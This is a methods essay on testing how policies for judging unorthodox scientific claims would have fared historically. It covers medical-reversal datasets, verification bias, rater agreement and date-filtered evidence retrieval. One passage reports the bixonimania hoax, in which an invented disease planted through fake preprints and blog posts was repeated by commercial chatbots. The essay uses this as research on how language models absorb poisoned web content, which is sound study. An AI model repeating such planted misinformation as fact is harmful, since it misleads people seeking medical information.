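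Even a critic who was right may not have held a minority view. Herrera-Perez and colleagues counted a practice as established if guidelines recommended it or if they could prove that doctors used it outside trials, and they acknowledge that this definition may be broad. A device that only a few hospitals used could therefore count as established, even if most of the field agreed with its critics.

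Hormone therapy after the menopause shows how much work a single entry can take. By the 1990s clinicians prescribed it very widely, and many took it as established that it protected the heart. Hemminki and McPherson (1997), in *Impact of postmenopausal hormone therapy on cardiovascular events and cancer*, pooled trials that had studied other effects of the hormones, looking for evidence on heart disease and cancer. The trials were mostly small and short, and they gave no convincing evidence either way. The paper is a named and dated challenge to an accepted belief, but the tester should record it as saying that nobody had shown a benefit, and shouldn't credit the two researchers with the stronger claim that there was none.

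The outcome should also specify which people it applies to. The Women's Health Initiative, a large American trial, stopped testing combined hormones in 2002 because women taking them had more cardiovascular disease and cancer. But most participants had started treatment long after menopause. The review *Menopausal Hormone Therapy and Cardiovascular Risk* explains that later analyses suggested the risks may differ for younger women. A claim about women who start late is therefore closer to settled than a claim about all women.

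Breast cancer screening is a harder case. The list of reversals includes the old American advice that women in their forties should have a mammogram every one to two years. It is there because of a trial with 160,921 participants. After almost 11 years, women assigned to screening had a 17% lower death rate from breast cancer, but the confidence interval ran from a 34% reduction to a 4% increase. Herrera-Perez and colleagues coded this as a negative result because it wasn't statistically significant. That is a reasonable rule for deciding whether a practice is proven, but a nonsignificant result doesn't show that critics who saw no benefit were right. The official advice has since changed again. The U.S. Preventive Services Task Force, an influential expert board, now recommends screening every other year from age 40 (*Final Recommendation Statement*, 2024). Mann writes in Scientific American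 that the data had changed little throughout the controversy, which suggests that experts disagreed mostly about how to weigh a large benefit for a few women against smaller harms to many.

Many of the other outcomes are not firmly settled. Systematic reviews confirmed 209 of the 396 reversals (53%) and were inconclusive on 109. The remaining 78 had no systematic review. *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis* (Haslam, Gill and colleagues, 2021) applied a similar method to three cancer journals and found 64 reversals, of which systematic reviews confirmed only 20 (31%). Another 41 (64%) had no systematic review, so each of those outcomes may depend on one trial. A tester who wants settled outcomes could begin with the confirmed reversals and add others only after checking them separately.

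Haslam and colleagues also measured how long doctors had used each practice before the trial that contradicted it. The median was nine years, which is a minimum because they counted from the earliest published evidence of use they found. A typical critic would thus have had some years to object, and the tester can choose a time slice in that period.

As with MedChangeQA, the tester should start with all 1,644 trials of established practices, not just the 396 in which the practice failed. The test also needs critics whose genuine minority hypothesis turned out to be wrong because the practice did well in its trial. The tester must also merge duplicates, since counting the same dispute twice would make the sample look larger than it is. For example, two of the 20 reversals that Herrera-Perez and colleagues summarise in their article concern the same operation, heart bypass surgery without a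 heart-lung machine.

For more recent changes, the tester could use ChronoEvo, a collection of 1,709 revisions to clinical guidelines. Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) compiled it from 275 guidelines with successive versions in *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*. It pairs each old recommendation with the new one, which would make it convenient for finding official positions that later changed. Additions are the most common of its 12 types of change, with 541 cases, but they are the least promising for this purpose because a guideline that adds advice on a new drug hasn't necessarily rejected anything before. Replacements and removals are better places to look. Because ChronoEvo contains only recommendations that changed, the tester can use it to find candidates but not as a sampling frame.

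All of these sources cover medicine, and Herrera-Perez and colleagues note that 92% of their reversals came from trials in high-income countries. An error rate measured on claims from these sources would be weak evidence of how a policy treats unusual ideas in geology or physics.

### Four rules for including a claim

A sampling frame supplies candidates, and the tester then needs rules for deciding which of them are usable. Four requirements cover the main problems.

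| Requirement | What the tester must find | In the barley example |
|---|---|---|
| Datable first statement | A document that states the claim, with a publication date | The pathologists' first paper, from 1993 |
| Named proponents | Researchers who argued for the claim and reported or analysed data | The two pathologists |
| Documented majority rejection | Sources from the time which show that most of the field doubted the claim | A review that calls the fungus implausible |
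| Settled outcome | Later reviews or textbooks that agree on whether the claim is correct | Reviews that accept the fungus by 2009 |

A claim's date has to be when the claim itself was made, not when a vague forerunner appeared. Admirers of a successful theory often find hints of it in much older work, and a tester who dated the theory from those hints would be testing the policy on evidence that didn't yet amount to a hypothesis.

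If a claim's proponents are named, the tester can check that it was genuine by looking up who funded them and whether they really collected their data. Anonymous rumours don't qualify, even if they turned out to be true.

Majority rejection is the hardest requirement to document, because scientists rarely vote on a hypothesis. Statements by officials can be misleading evidence of what a field believes. In March 2020 the World Health Organization declared that COVID-19 was not airborne. Mann reports that this astounded air-pollution specialists, who knew that much larger particles travel long distances through the air. "Most of the field" could therefore mean infectious-disease doctors or aerosol scientists, so the tester has to name the field before counting opinions in it. Surveys, textbooks and review articles from the time are better evidence than a press statement, as are published attacks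 on the claim by several independent critics.

The last requirement, that the outcome be settled, excludes open questions such as the origin of COVID-19. It also favours factual claims over recommendations, because a claim like "Screening from age 40 reduces deaths from breast cancer" can be settled even while experts disagree about whether to recommend screening at that age. A claim can meet this requirement whether it turned out to be true or false. Ideally, the people who apply the other three requirements, like those who code the answers, don't know the outcome.

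### Claims that proved wrong and claims that were planted

Vindicated claims show only how often a policy hides something true. The test needs two control groups to show what else the policy does.

The first group consists of genuine minority hypotheses that proved wrong. They must meet the same four requirements and should come from the same sampling frame. Critics of treatments that later did well in trials are one source. This group lets the tester check whether the policy is any more likely to dismiss mistaken claims than vindicated ones. If it dismisses 30% of each, its dismissals contain no information about which minority ideas are correct.

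The second group consists of manufactured claims with documented origins. Tobacco companies are the standard example of an industry campaign, because lawsuits in the 1990s brought out internal papers that show how the companies paid for research to cast doubt on the harms of smoking. The documents that prove a campaign usually appear years after it begins. The tester should set the time slice before they appear, because almost any policy would pass if the evidence pack contained proof of the deception.

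A claim isn't manufactured just because an industry promoted it heavily. Mann describes how American railway companies in the late 19th century distributed huge numbers of leaflets that presented the dry southern plains as a garden, because they wanted settlers there. Their advertising drew on the work of Samuel Aughey, a University of Nebraska scientist who argued in 1880 that ploughed soil holds more rain, which then evaporates and produces more rain. Droughts in the 1890s and 1930s ended hopes that farming would bring rain. But the railways advertised openly, and nothing in Mann's account suggests that Aughey was insincere. On that evidence, his theory was an honest mistake that wealthy companies promoted, and it doesn't belong among the manufactured claims.

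A recent experiment provides a claim whose origin is certain. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented *bixonimania*, an eye condition in which light from screens supposedly causes sore eyes and discoloured eyelids. She explains in Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably* that she wanted to show her students how information from the web ends up in language models. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, her team posted two blog articles and two preprints (papers that no reviewer has checked) in early 2024. The lead author's name roughly means "lying loser". One paper stated that it was made up, and the acknowledgements thanked colleagues on the Starship Enterprise.

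Chatbots repeated the claim anyway. In April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania an intriguing and relatively rare condition, and Google's Gemini attributed it to too much blue light. Osmanovic Thunström recalls that when she described only symptoms, the chatbots first suggested conditions such as allergies and conjunctivitis, then named bixonimania after those were ruled out. An article in a peer-reviewed journal later cited one of the preprints and described bixonimania as an emerging condition. She believes this led the models to present the disease as real with more confidence, but the interview includes no measurement of this.

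The tester could set the time slice in mid-2024, after the papers became public but before the hoax did. Kumar (2026), in *AI medical misinformation fooled every major chatbot*, dates one of the papers to 15 March 2024 and writes that many commercial chatbots began to call the disease fictional after *Nature* published an article about it on 7 April 2026. On a pack from mid-2024, the publication rule would dismiss bixonimania, since no group had published peer-reviewed data of its own. The authority rule would give "contested" if no official body had mentioned the disease. The origin rule's result is less clear. One paper states that its contents are invented, but it names only an invented author, and the rule requires a document that identifies who was responsible. Read strictly, the rule would also give "contested", despite this statement.

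Bixonimania should be only one item in the group, and probably an easy one. An AI that reads the papers closely can reject them without any knowledge of medicine, because they thank the crew of the Enterprise, which real deceivers wouldn't do. Osmanovic Thunström also didn't attempt a large campaign, so the case can't test a policy against hundreds of coordinated pages.

The manufactured and genuine claims should resemble each other in subject, age and amount of apparent support. If all the manufactured claims came from blogs and all the genuine ones from medical journals, a policy that trusted journals would get a perfect score without evaluating the claims themselves.

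### Correct ideas that nobody settled

A good sampling frame prevents one kind of selection bias, but including only claims with settled outcomes introduces another. Researchers have less money and fewer collaborators for ideas their field rejects, so these ideas may wait longer for a decisive study, or never get one, even if they are correct.

People who evaluate medical tests call this problem *verification bias*. It can arise when patients with a positive result get a definitive examination more often than patients with a negative one, so the examined patients don't represent everyone who took the test. In the historical test, the later verdict takes the place of the definitive examination. The policy didn't exist in the 1990s, so it can't have held any research back. But it relies on some of the same signs that funders and editors used at the time, such as an official denial or a lack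 of independent groups, so the claims it dismisses will often be ones that attracted little study.

Here is an invented example with 100 correct minority hypotheses:

| | Policy dismisses | Policy does not dismiss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct hypotheses | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| Share that the field ever settles | 20% | 60% | |
| Correct hypotheses with a verdict | 6 | 42 | 48 |

The policy wrongly dismisses 30% of all the correct hypotheses. But the tester sees only the 48 that have a verdict, and the policy dismissed 6 of those. The measured rate is therefore 12.5%, which makes the policy look less than half as harmful as it is.

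The size of this effect in real science is unknown, but many questions are not revisited. Of the 13,657 distinct questions in the Cochrane data, only 1,535 (11%) had more than one review. Vladika and colleagues did not examine whether unpopular treatments were less likely to get an update. There is also some evidence that whether a treatment is retested depends on who funds the research. Industry alone funded 9% of the trials behind the 396 reversals, whereas Herrera-Perez and colleagues cite industry-funded shares of 35% to 49% among registered trials in 2006–2014. Companies may prefer to test new products. Whatever the reason, a critic of an established treatment usually needs a public or charitable funder.

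*Reweighting* can correct the measured rate if the tester knows how often claims in each column get settled. When the field settles 20% of the dismissed hypotheses, each one with a verdict stands for five, because 1/0.2 = 5. Each of the others stands for 1/0.6, or about 1.67. The calculation is then:

(6 / 0.2) / (6 / 0.2 + 42 / 0.6) = 30 / (30 + 70) = 30%

This recovers the true rate, but only because the example gives the settlement rates for *correct* hypotheses. Nobody can observe those rates in practice, because an unsettled hypothesis may or may not be correct. The tester can observe only how often claims of any kind get settled. Suppose the sampling frame contains 150 claims that the policy dismisses and 200 that it doesn't, and that 30 of the first group and 120 of the second have been settled, either for or against. The settlement rates are again 20% and 60%, and the tester would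 use them as estimates of the rates for correct hypotheses.

The substitution is safe if being dismissed reduces the chance of a verdict by the same factor for correct claims as for claims in general. Only the ratio between the two rates matters, so with 10% and 30% the formula would still give 30%. But the assumption may not hold. A single failed trial may end interest in an unpopular treatment that doesn't work, whereas one that works may need several successful trials before sceptics accept it. Correct but unpopular claims would then be settled less often than the frame suggests, and the corrected rate would still be too low. But a correct claim may also keep producing encouraging results that attract new researchers, which would push the error in the opposite direction.

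The result is sensitive to this assumption. If the settlement rate for dismissed hypotheses were 10% instead of 20%, and the other rate stayed at 60%, the same 6 and 42 cases would give a false-positive rate of 46%. A settlement rate of 30% would give a false-positive rate of 22%. The tester should therefore publish the unweighted figure along with corrected ones for a range of plausible settlement rates.

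Weighting cannot correct for a type of idea that has no cases in the test. If two researchers gave up a correct idea in 1995 because nobody would fund the next experiment, and nobody has returned to it since, it has no verdict and cannot be included. If every idea of that type met the same fate, the test could not show how many of them the policy would have dismissed.

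## Deciding what the later scientific verdict was

In the barley example, the verdict was easy to record because the claim about the fungus was accepted in the field's reviews by 2009. Real fields rarely settle a question so clearly, and the tester usually has to infer the verdict from documents written for other purposes. Mistakes in this step directly affect the measured error rate. If the tester wrongly records a claim as accepted, the test will count a policy that dismissed it as having hidden a true claim.

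### Reviews, guidelines and panels

A systematic review is usually the best place to start, because it has a date and its authors explain how they searched and what they included. The main problem is that many of the medical reversals had no review, or only an inconclusive one. A review may also answer a related question rather than test the claim itself. For example, a review finding that fungicide raises barley yields would fit the fungus theory without proving it, since the fungicide might be killing something else.

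A guideline change shows what an official body told practitioners to do, and from what date. But these bodies also change their advice because of cost, safety or values, as the mammography dispute showed. If a body drops a drug from its guideline because a cheaper one has arrived, it hasn't rejected the claim that the old drug works.

At a consensus conference, a panel hears the evidence and publishes a joint statement, which is easy to date and quote. However, the organiser picks the panel, and members who disagree may settle on wording vague enough for everyone to sign, so the tester should check the statement against later reviews.

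Some fields also keep expert databases that record the current status of each claim. NASA's Exoplanet Archive, for example, lists which reported planets astronomers have confirmed and which turned out to be false positives. In *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?*, Ai, Wu and colleagues (2026) used this archive and four other databases to label 718 claims about proteins, genes, atomic nuclei and planets. They warn that their labels may inherit the databases' gaps and delays.

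### Asking scientists directly

A survey can put the exact claim to the relevant scientists. In June 2023, a group of philosophers and social scientists invited 20,085 scientists at 30 institutions in 12 countries to rate their agreement with the statement that science had established "beyond reasonable doubt" that a virus causes COVID-19. Of the 6,807 who replied (33.9%), 93.2% agreed or strongly agreed (Vickers, Adamo and colleagues, 2024, *Development of a novel methodology for ascertaining scientific opinion*).

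That seems low for a claim that hardly any scientist disputes. Physicists agreed slightly more often than average (93.5%), so lack of expertise doesn't explain the low figure. The wording probably explains some of it. At CONICET, Argentina's leading public research institution, only 78% agreed. A follow-up there replaced "beyond reasonable doubt" with a Spanish sentence meaning "Scientific evidence shows us that COVID-19 is caused by a virus", and 142 of 143 respondents agreed. The follow-up drew fewer replies, so the wording wasn't the only difference. Vickers and colleagues also suspect that some Argentine scientists treated the first survey as a philosophy question, because the colleague who sent it introduced herself as a philosopher.

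They conclude that a fixed threshold such as 95% agreement means little. The score also depends on choices such as whether to drop neutral answers or give "strongly agree" double weight. They propose using an undisputed claim as a baseline. If about 93% of scientists accept the viral cause of COVID-19 under this method, another claim that scores about 93% under the same method is solidly accepted too.

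Non-response is harder to deal with. Agreement was 95.2% after the first 4,505 replies and 93.2% at the end, so only about 89% of the last 2,302 respondents agreed. A survey of astrobiologists showed a similar fall, from 89.7% after two days to 86.5%. If slow responders agree less often, the scientists who never replied may agree even less often.

For the historical test, a survey can show what a field thinks now but not when it reached that view. Surveys also work better for famous claims, because many scientists have no opinion on claims far from their own field. Few physicists, for example, have an opinion on barley disease. Surveying only the specialists would fix that, but there may be just a few dozen of them. C-SCOPE, the Durham University centre that runs the survey network, says that more than 80 institutions have provisionally agreed to take part in 2024–27, which should make large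 surveys easier to repeat.

### Reading agreement from citations

The sociologists Uri Shwed and Peter Bearman developed a way to detect scientific consensus without asking experts. *The Temporal Structure of Scientific Consensus Formation* (2010) starts from Bruno Latour's idea that an accepted fact becomes a "black box", which scientists use without re-examining it. Shwed and Bearman collect the papers on an issue, map which ones cite which, and measure how far the network splits into groups of papers that mostly cite each other. As a consensus forms, the network should become less divided.

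The usual measure of such a split is *modularity*, the share of citations that stay within a camp minus the share that would do so by chance. Suppose the barley papers of the 1990s form two equal camps, and 90 of their 100 citations stay within a camp. By chance about 50 would, so the modularity is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. If only 60 of 100 stay within a camp in the 2000s, modularity falls to 0.1.

*Symmetry Is Beautiful*, Shwed and Bearman's reply to critics, describes three patterns of research. Research on smoking in the 1950s was cyclical, meaning it stagnated around old questions. A tester who saw this pattern would have a reason not to date the verdict on smoking to those years. Climate research followed a spiral, in which answers quickly raised new questions. Work on autism and vaccines was flat, because researchers were responding to outside criticism that was irrelevant to the science.

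The method may show that researchers in a field have stopped arguing, but somebody still has to read the papers to find out which side won. The reply also discusses an objection by Bruggeman, Traag and Uitermark that the method does not separate positive from negative citations. Two camps that constantly cite each other to disagree could look like one united field.

Modularity can also change for unrelated reasons. *Mapping Interdisciplinary Fields*, a study of two HIV/AIDS journals, found that it mostly rose between 1988 and 2008 but dropped sharply in the late 1990s, after the journals began labelling their articles by discipline. *Establishing ground truth in the traumatic brain injury literature* used modularity as a sign of specialisation and found that, contrary to expectation, it fell after the 1980s. A tester could reasonably use citations to check the date of a verdict taken from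 reviews, but shouldn't rely on citations alone.

### Writing the verdict down

Whatever the sources, the tester should record each verdict in the same form. This is the record for the barley example:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Exact claim | "A soil fungus causes the leaf disease in barley", copied from the 1993 paper |
| Outcome | Accepted (the other options are accepted in part, rejected and unsettled) |
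| Date | 2009, when the second of two independent reviews accepted the claim |
| Sources | The two reviews, with the sentences that state the conclusion |
| Confidence | High: no later review disagrees |

The exact wording of the claim needs the most care, because small changes can reverse the verdict. Ai and colleagues label the claim "CSK directly activates SRC" as refuted. CSK is a protein that acts on SRC, but by switching it off. The vaguer claim "CSK regulates SRC" would have been correct. In three other cases, their experts found that a database had the right pair of proteins but the wrong direction of effect.

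Scientists often accept a weaker claim than the one first proposed. If the 2009 reviews had concluded that the fungus causes the disease only in soils that lack manganese, the two pathologists and their opponents would each have been partly right. The tester should record such a verdict as "accepted in part", note which part, and publish the error rate with and without these cases.

Hindsight makes the verdict harder to decide, because someone who knows how a dispute ended can easily restate the original claim in the form that survived, or exaggerate the opposition to it. A tester who takes the claim from a later retelling may score one that nobody made at the time. Slate Star Codex's *Learning To Love Scientific Consensus* (2017) gives the example of Robert Bakker, who helped convince palaeontologists that dinosaurs were warm-blooded. He learned the idea from his professor at Yale, who already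 belonged to a minority that held it, though Bakker is often remembered as a lone rebel. Within seven years of his first paper, *Scientific American* ran an article about a "dinosaur renaissance". The article shows that people took the idea seriously, but not that the field had accepted it. The claim that "dinosaurs were warm-blooded" also doesn't specify which dinosaurs, or how warm.

### A protocol that grades questions against later papers

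Mao has the most detailed published procedure for this kind of grading, although for AI-generated research questions instead of disputed claims. It has six steps:

1. Choose a cut-off date. In the main study this is 31 December 2020.
2. Let a system generate questions using only papers from before the cut-off. The first *past corpus* holds 2,512 papers on the atmospheres of planets outside the solar system. Each question must list the earlier papers behind it.
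3. Freeze the questions. Nobody may edit them after this point.
4. Collect a separate *future corpus*, in this case 1,891 papers from 2021 to 2026.
5. For each question, retrieve the eight future papers whose titles and abstracts are most similar to it.
6. Have a judge read those abstracts and assign two labels. The judge is a language model, GPT-4.1, which may cite only the eight papers. People then review its labels for the headline results.

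The first label describes what happened to the question: *answered*, *partially addressed*, *posed but open* (other researchers asked it too but did not resolve it) or *not addressed*. The second describes what happened to the premise behind it: *supported*, *refuted*, *weakened*, *still plausible* or *not applicable*.

One of the first ten questions shows why two scales are useful. A 2017 analysis found surprisingly little water in the atmosphere of the planet HD 209458b. The question was whether this was a fact about the planet or an artefact of the analysis. By 2025, three independent analyses had found an ordinary amount of water. This answered the question and refuted its premise. A single scale would have recorded only one of these results.

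The same question illustrates the hindsight problem. Its first draft took the low water level for granted, and people who knew the literature after 2020 reworded it before the freeze. Mao argues that the edit made the question easier to test without giving away the answer, but concedes that a test on past data can't fully exclude hindsight. Freezing the question only prevents later changes. In the historical test, copying the claim word for word from an old paper would protect better against hindsight.

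Later research engaged with all ten questions in some way. It answered two, partially addressed seven and left one open. Ten questions are too few to compare methods, so Mao then ran larger sets against 5,754 future papers. These are the results for four methods with 125 questions each:

| How the questions were produced | Addressed or posed by later papers | Answered | Premise refuted |
|---|---|---|---|
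| A template filled in from random papers | 73% | 11% | 0% |
| A language model that read sample abstracts | 96% | 15% | 0% |
| A program that found conflicting papers, plus a template | 77% | 25% | 2.4% |
| The same program, plus a language model to write the question | 74% | 39% | 13% |

The language model working alone produced broad questions that almost every later paper touched on but few resolved. Later papers more often answered questions built on a specific conflict between papers. The best method also outperformed the language model at cut-offs in 2010, 2015 and 2024. For the 2024 cut-off, the later papers date from after the judge model's training data ends.

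When Mao gave the judge papers retrieved for a different question, the judge still reported some engagement for 20% of the questions, compared with 74% when it had the correct papers. When the ten original questions were run against the larger future corpus, four labels changed. A verdict can therefore depend on which later papers the judge is given.

### How well the raters agreed

Mao then had seven raters label the same 90 questions. Five were language models. The two human raters were a professional annotation team, counted as one rater, and a non-expert who was first author on the system that had generated the ten original questions. Neither human rater knew which system had generated a question or had seen the models' answers.

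The two human raters gave the same label in only 41–44% of cases, depending on the scale. Even this overstates their agreement, because two people who pick labels at random will sometimes match. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is calculated from how often each rater uses each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. The human raters had a kappa of 0.17 on both scales.

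The two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, gave 67 of the 90 questions the same outcome label, or 74%. Their published kappa of 0.60 implies a chance agreement of about 36%:

(0.74 − 0.36) / (1 − 0.36) ≈ 0.60

Two raters can apply the labels in the same way and both be wrong, so the models' agreement with each other does not show that they are the better raters. When GPT-4.1 labelled the sample again, it had a kappa above 0.9 with itself, which measures its consistency rather than its accuracy. Models from different companies are less alike than two runs of one model, but they learn from much of the same text and may have picked up the same idea of what "answered" means. Two older models, GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo, reached a kappa of 0.71 with each other partly because both almost never used the "answered" label.

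The five models' agreement scores with the professional team ranged from 0.17 to 0.26, and the two newest scored 0.21. Checking one of the two newest models only against the other would have given a score about three times as high. Even on the 31 questions where the professional team felt most certain, its agreement with GPT-4.1 was only 0.11.

Mao attributes the disagreement more to the labels than to the raters, because the instructions didn't specify how much progress counts as answering a question. This is plausible, but the study had only one pair of human raters, and one of them wasn't an expert. Two astronomers might have agreed more. The paper is also a single-author preprint about one field, and it evaluates a system from its author's own project.

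The comparison between methods was more stable than the percentages. Three judges disagreed about how many questions were answered, but under all three the program with a language model answered more than the language model alone. The historical test's false-positive rate is the same kind of percentage, so it is less reliable than a comparison. When verdicts are doubtful, "policy A dismisses more vindicated claims than policy B" will usually be a safer conclusion than "policy A dismisses 35% of them".

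### When nobody found any evidence

A rater who searches the later literature and finds nothing in favour of a claim can easily record this as a rejection. Ai and colleagues allow this in their definition of "refute", which an AI system should choose if the evidence contradicts the claim or if a thorough search finds nothing to substantiate it. They argue that a claim carries the burden of proof.

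Most of their correct answers follow a stricter standard. The refuted claims include nuclear states that physicists later showed not to exist and protein interactions that database curators rejected for a stated biological reason. For one database, the team left out entries that curators had rejected only for lacking primary evidence.

This mismatch affects the scores. Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled 60.3% of 406 protein claims correctly when given one expert-chosen abstract, but only 52.2% when given five abstracts from an automatic search. In both cases it chose "refute" too often because it treated a failure to find support as a refutation.

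The wider definition can also reward a system for finding nothing. In SIGNOR, one of the protein databases, 63 of the 101 claims are refuted, so a program that always answered "refute" would score 62%, while Claude scored 66% with five abstracts. In the nuclear physics set, only 8 of 85 claims are refuted, so the same program would score 9%. If "refute" answers given after finding nothing were counted as "uncertain", the overall scores could only stay the same or fall, because the team counts "uncertain" as a miss. The published results don't show how much they would change.

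Here is what the same shortcut would do to the historical test, with invented numbers for 60 genuine minority hypotheses:

| Later outcome | Claims | Dismissed by the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 20 | 5 |
| Rejected on evidence | 15 | 6 |
| Never properly tested | 25 | 15 |

If the tester keeps the last two rows apart, 11 of the dismissed claims have a verdict, and 6 of those 11 (55%) were wrong. If the tester counts the untested claims as rejected, 21 of 26 dismissed claims (81%) appear to have been wrong, which makes the policy's judgement look better. The false-positive rate on vindicated claims is 25% either way. Counting untested claims as rejected therefore misleads when someone uses the results to argue that the policy mostly dismisses bad ideas.

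Finding nothing is sometimes evidence against a claim. The 2017 analysis of HD 209458b also reported signs of ammonia or hydrogen cyanide, but later observations with instruments that could have detected larger amounts put strict upper limits on both. A rater should record a rejection only if someone carried out a search that would probably have found the effect.

### A procedure for setting verdicts

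1. **Freeze the claims.** Copy each one from its original paper before anyone collects the later literature, and fix the search that will find that literature.

2. **Use at least two blinded raters who know the field.** They work separately and don't see how any policy labelled the claim. An expert can't forget how a famous dispute ended, but can at least be kept from knowing which verdicts would make a policy look good.

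3. **Measure human agreement before scoring anything.** Mao recommends such a gate but doesn't set a number. A kappa of 0.6 on about 100 practice claims would be a reasonable minimum, though any threshold is partly arbitrary. With 90 claims, a measured kappa of 0.60 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.46 to 0.74, so a much smaller trial would tell the tester little. If the raters fall short, the tester should replace vague criteria with ones that people can check, such as "two reviews by separate teams accept the claim", and try again on new claims.

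4. **Resolve disagreements, but publish the original kappa.** For SIGNOR, Ai and colleagues took the majority view of three experts and discussed the difficult cases until they agreed. Discussion improves the final labels without making the first ones any more reliable. The error-rate calculation can then allow for the wrong verdicts that remain.

5. **Keep an "unsettled" category.** These claims stay out of the error rates, but the tester publishes how many there were and how the policy labelled them, so that readers can judge the risk of verification bias.

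6. **Set a date for checking the verdicts again.** Five years is a sensible default, or sooner if a major new review appears. Cochrane's answer changed on a third of the questions it reviewed more than once, so some verdicts will change too. The tester should keep the old record, add the new one, and recalculate the error rates.

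## Rebuilding the evidence as it stood on each date

After recording a claim and its verdict, the tester needs the documents that people could have read while the question was still open. A mistake in this evidence pack distorts the results for every policy. The most damaging mistake is to let in knowledge of how the dispute ended, which can come from a document that was changed later or from the person who chooses the documents.

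### Dates, searches and copies

The tester should choose time slices by a rule fixed before anyone looks at the evidence. One simple rule is to take the first 1 January after the claim's first publication, and then every fourth 1 January until the verdict. In the barley example the first paper appeared in 1993 and the field accepted the claim in 2009, so the slices fall in 1994, 1998, 2002 and 2006.

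The choice of date matters because a policy's answer can change over time. Suppose that in 2000 a second laboratory publishes data supporting the fungus claim. The publication rule, which requires two independent groups, then dismisses the claim in 1994 and 1998 but not in 2002 or 2006. A tester who picked only one date could make the rule look bad by choosing 1999 or good by choosing 2001. The four-year interval is arbitrary, and a fast-moving field may need a shorter one, but the tester should use the same interval for every claim in a field.

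The searches also need a fixed pattern, such as one query for the disease, one for the proposed cause and one for the accepted cause. The tester fills in the words from documents that existed at the time slice. If mycologists renamed the barley fungus in 2004, a search for the new name would mostly find papers written after the theory became respectable. In a real example from psychology, researchers now use the term *hindsight bias* for the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable once one knows it. Fischhoff called it "creeping determinism" in the 1975 paper that started the research, reprinted as *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), so a search for the modern term could miss that paper.

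For each document, the tester saves a full copy and records the query that found it, the publication date and the source of that date. The tester also stores a *hash*, a short string of characters that a program computes from the file. If anyone later changes even a comma in the file, its new hash will not match the stored one.

Many documents have more than one date or version:

| Document | What belongs in the pack |
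|---|---|
| Article that appeared online before print | The article, from its online date. The dates of submission and acceptance don't count, because the public couldn't read it yet. |
| Preprint with several versions | The latest version posted by the time slice |
| Article that the journal later corrected | The original text, plus the correction if it appeared by the time slice |
| Article that the journal later retracted | The text without the retraction stamp, unless the retraction came by the time slice |
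| Guideline or textbook with several editions | The latest edition published by the time slice |
| Web page | A copy that an archive captured by the time slice |

When a document gives only a year, the tester should treat it as published on 31 December. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (Zhang, Chen and Stadie, 2026) uses the same convention for vague dates.

Dates in databases need to be checked against the documents. The PubMed Central archive lists Fischhoff's paper under August 2003, when the reprint appeared. PSNet's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2005), an entry in an American database on patient safety, cites the original journal but gives the year as 2006, later than the entry's own date. A filter for papers from before 1990 would miss Fischhoff's paper in both databases.

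Some sources, such as conference talks, farm advisers' leaflets and small regional journals, never went online. A tester can estimate how many are missing from the pack by checking the reference lists of the documents already in it. If those lists include 40 earlier works on the disease and the pack contains 30 of them, its estimated coverage is 75%. The tester then orders the other 10 from libraries and publishes a list of any that nobody can find. This method can't detect works that nobody cited, which may include early support for an unpopular idea.

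### What date-filtered searches let through

It would be much quicker to use an ordinary search engine and ask only for pages from before the time slice. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*. They took 393 questions from the forecasting website Metaculus whose answers were already known, such as whether another state would join NATO before 2024. For each question they collected about 100 pages from Google, with the date filter set to the day the question opened. They did the same on DuckDuckGo, which returned usable results for 389 questions. A language model graded every page from 0 (no relevant information from after the cut-off) to 4 (the page reveals the answer).

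| | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| Pages with information from after the cut-off | 33% | 35% |
| Questions with at least one major leak (grade 3 or 4) | 71% | 81% |
| Questions with at least one page that revealed the answer | 41% | 55% |

Two people also graded 134 of the pages. With the two lowest grades merged, the model's grade matched theirs 76% of the time. Most disagreements were between neighbouring grades.

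Date filters were less reliable for earlier cut-offs. On Google, 46% of pages contained information from after the cut-off when it was set in 2021, compared with 27% when it was set in 2025, presumably because the older pages had had more time to change. This trend suggests that date filters would be even less reliable for a dispute from the 1990s, although the audit didn't test cut-offs before 2021.

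To find out whether leaks change a model's answers, El Lahib and colleagues compared forecasts using the *Brier score*, a standard measure of how accurate probabilities are:

Brier score = average of (*p* − *y*)²

Here *p* is the probability the forecaster gave, and *y* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25. In the historical test, *p* is the policy's probability that the claim is correct and *y* is the verdict. A policy that gave the fungus claim a 3% probability would score (0.03 − 1)² = 0.94, while one that gave it 40% would score 0.36.

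On 93 yes-or-no questions, the language model gpt-oss-120b scored 0.24 with leak-free pages, about the same as with no pages and barely better than answering 50% every time. With only the pages graded 3 or 4, it scored 0.11, the same as a forecaster who always put 67% on the correct answer.

This probably exaggerates the effect on an ordinary test. All 93 questions had at least one page that revealed the answer, and the model received only the leaky pages, about five per question, without the many clean pages that a real search would also return. The same model graded the pages and made the forecasts, so it may have misread a page the same way both times.

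Zhang and colleagues measured leakage when models ran their own searches. They used 827 questions that were resolved only after the models' training data ended, so later facts could enter only through the search. They split each model's reasoning into single claims, estimated how much each claim moved the forecast, and calculated the share of the total influence that came from claims nobody could have known on the forecast date. That share was between 16.7% and 18.5% for the three models with date-filtered search, and below 1% without search.

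### How later information gets into old documents

El Lahib and colleagues describe four ways in which later information got past the filters, and each has an equivalent in scientific archives.

The simplest way for later information to get in is that people update pages. For a question about North Korean missile launches with a cut-off in November 2021, the search returned a database that first appeared in 2017 but listed launches up to 2023. Scientific databases and online reviews change in the same way.

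Other leaks come from material around the document. The main text of a 2016 article about nuclear deterrence contained no later information, but a list of related articles on the page mentioned a missile launch in December 2023. On a journal's website, a paper from 1993 may appear beside its citation count and links to later articles that confirm it. The tester should therefore save the paper without the surrounding web page.

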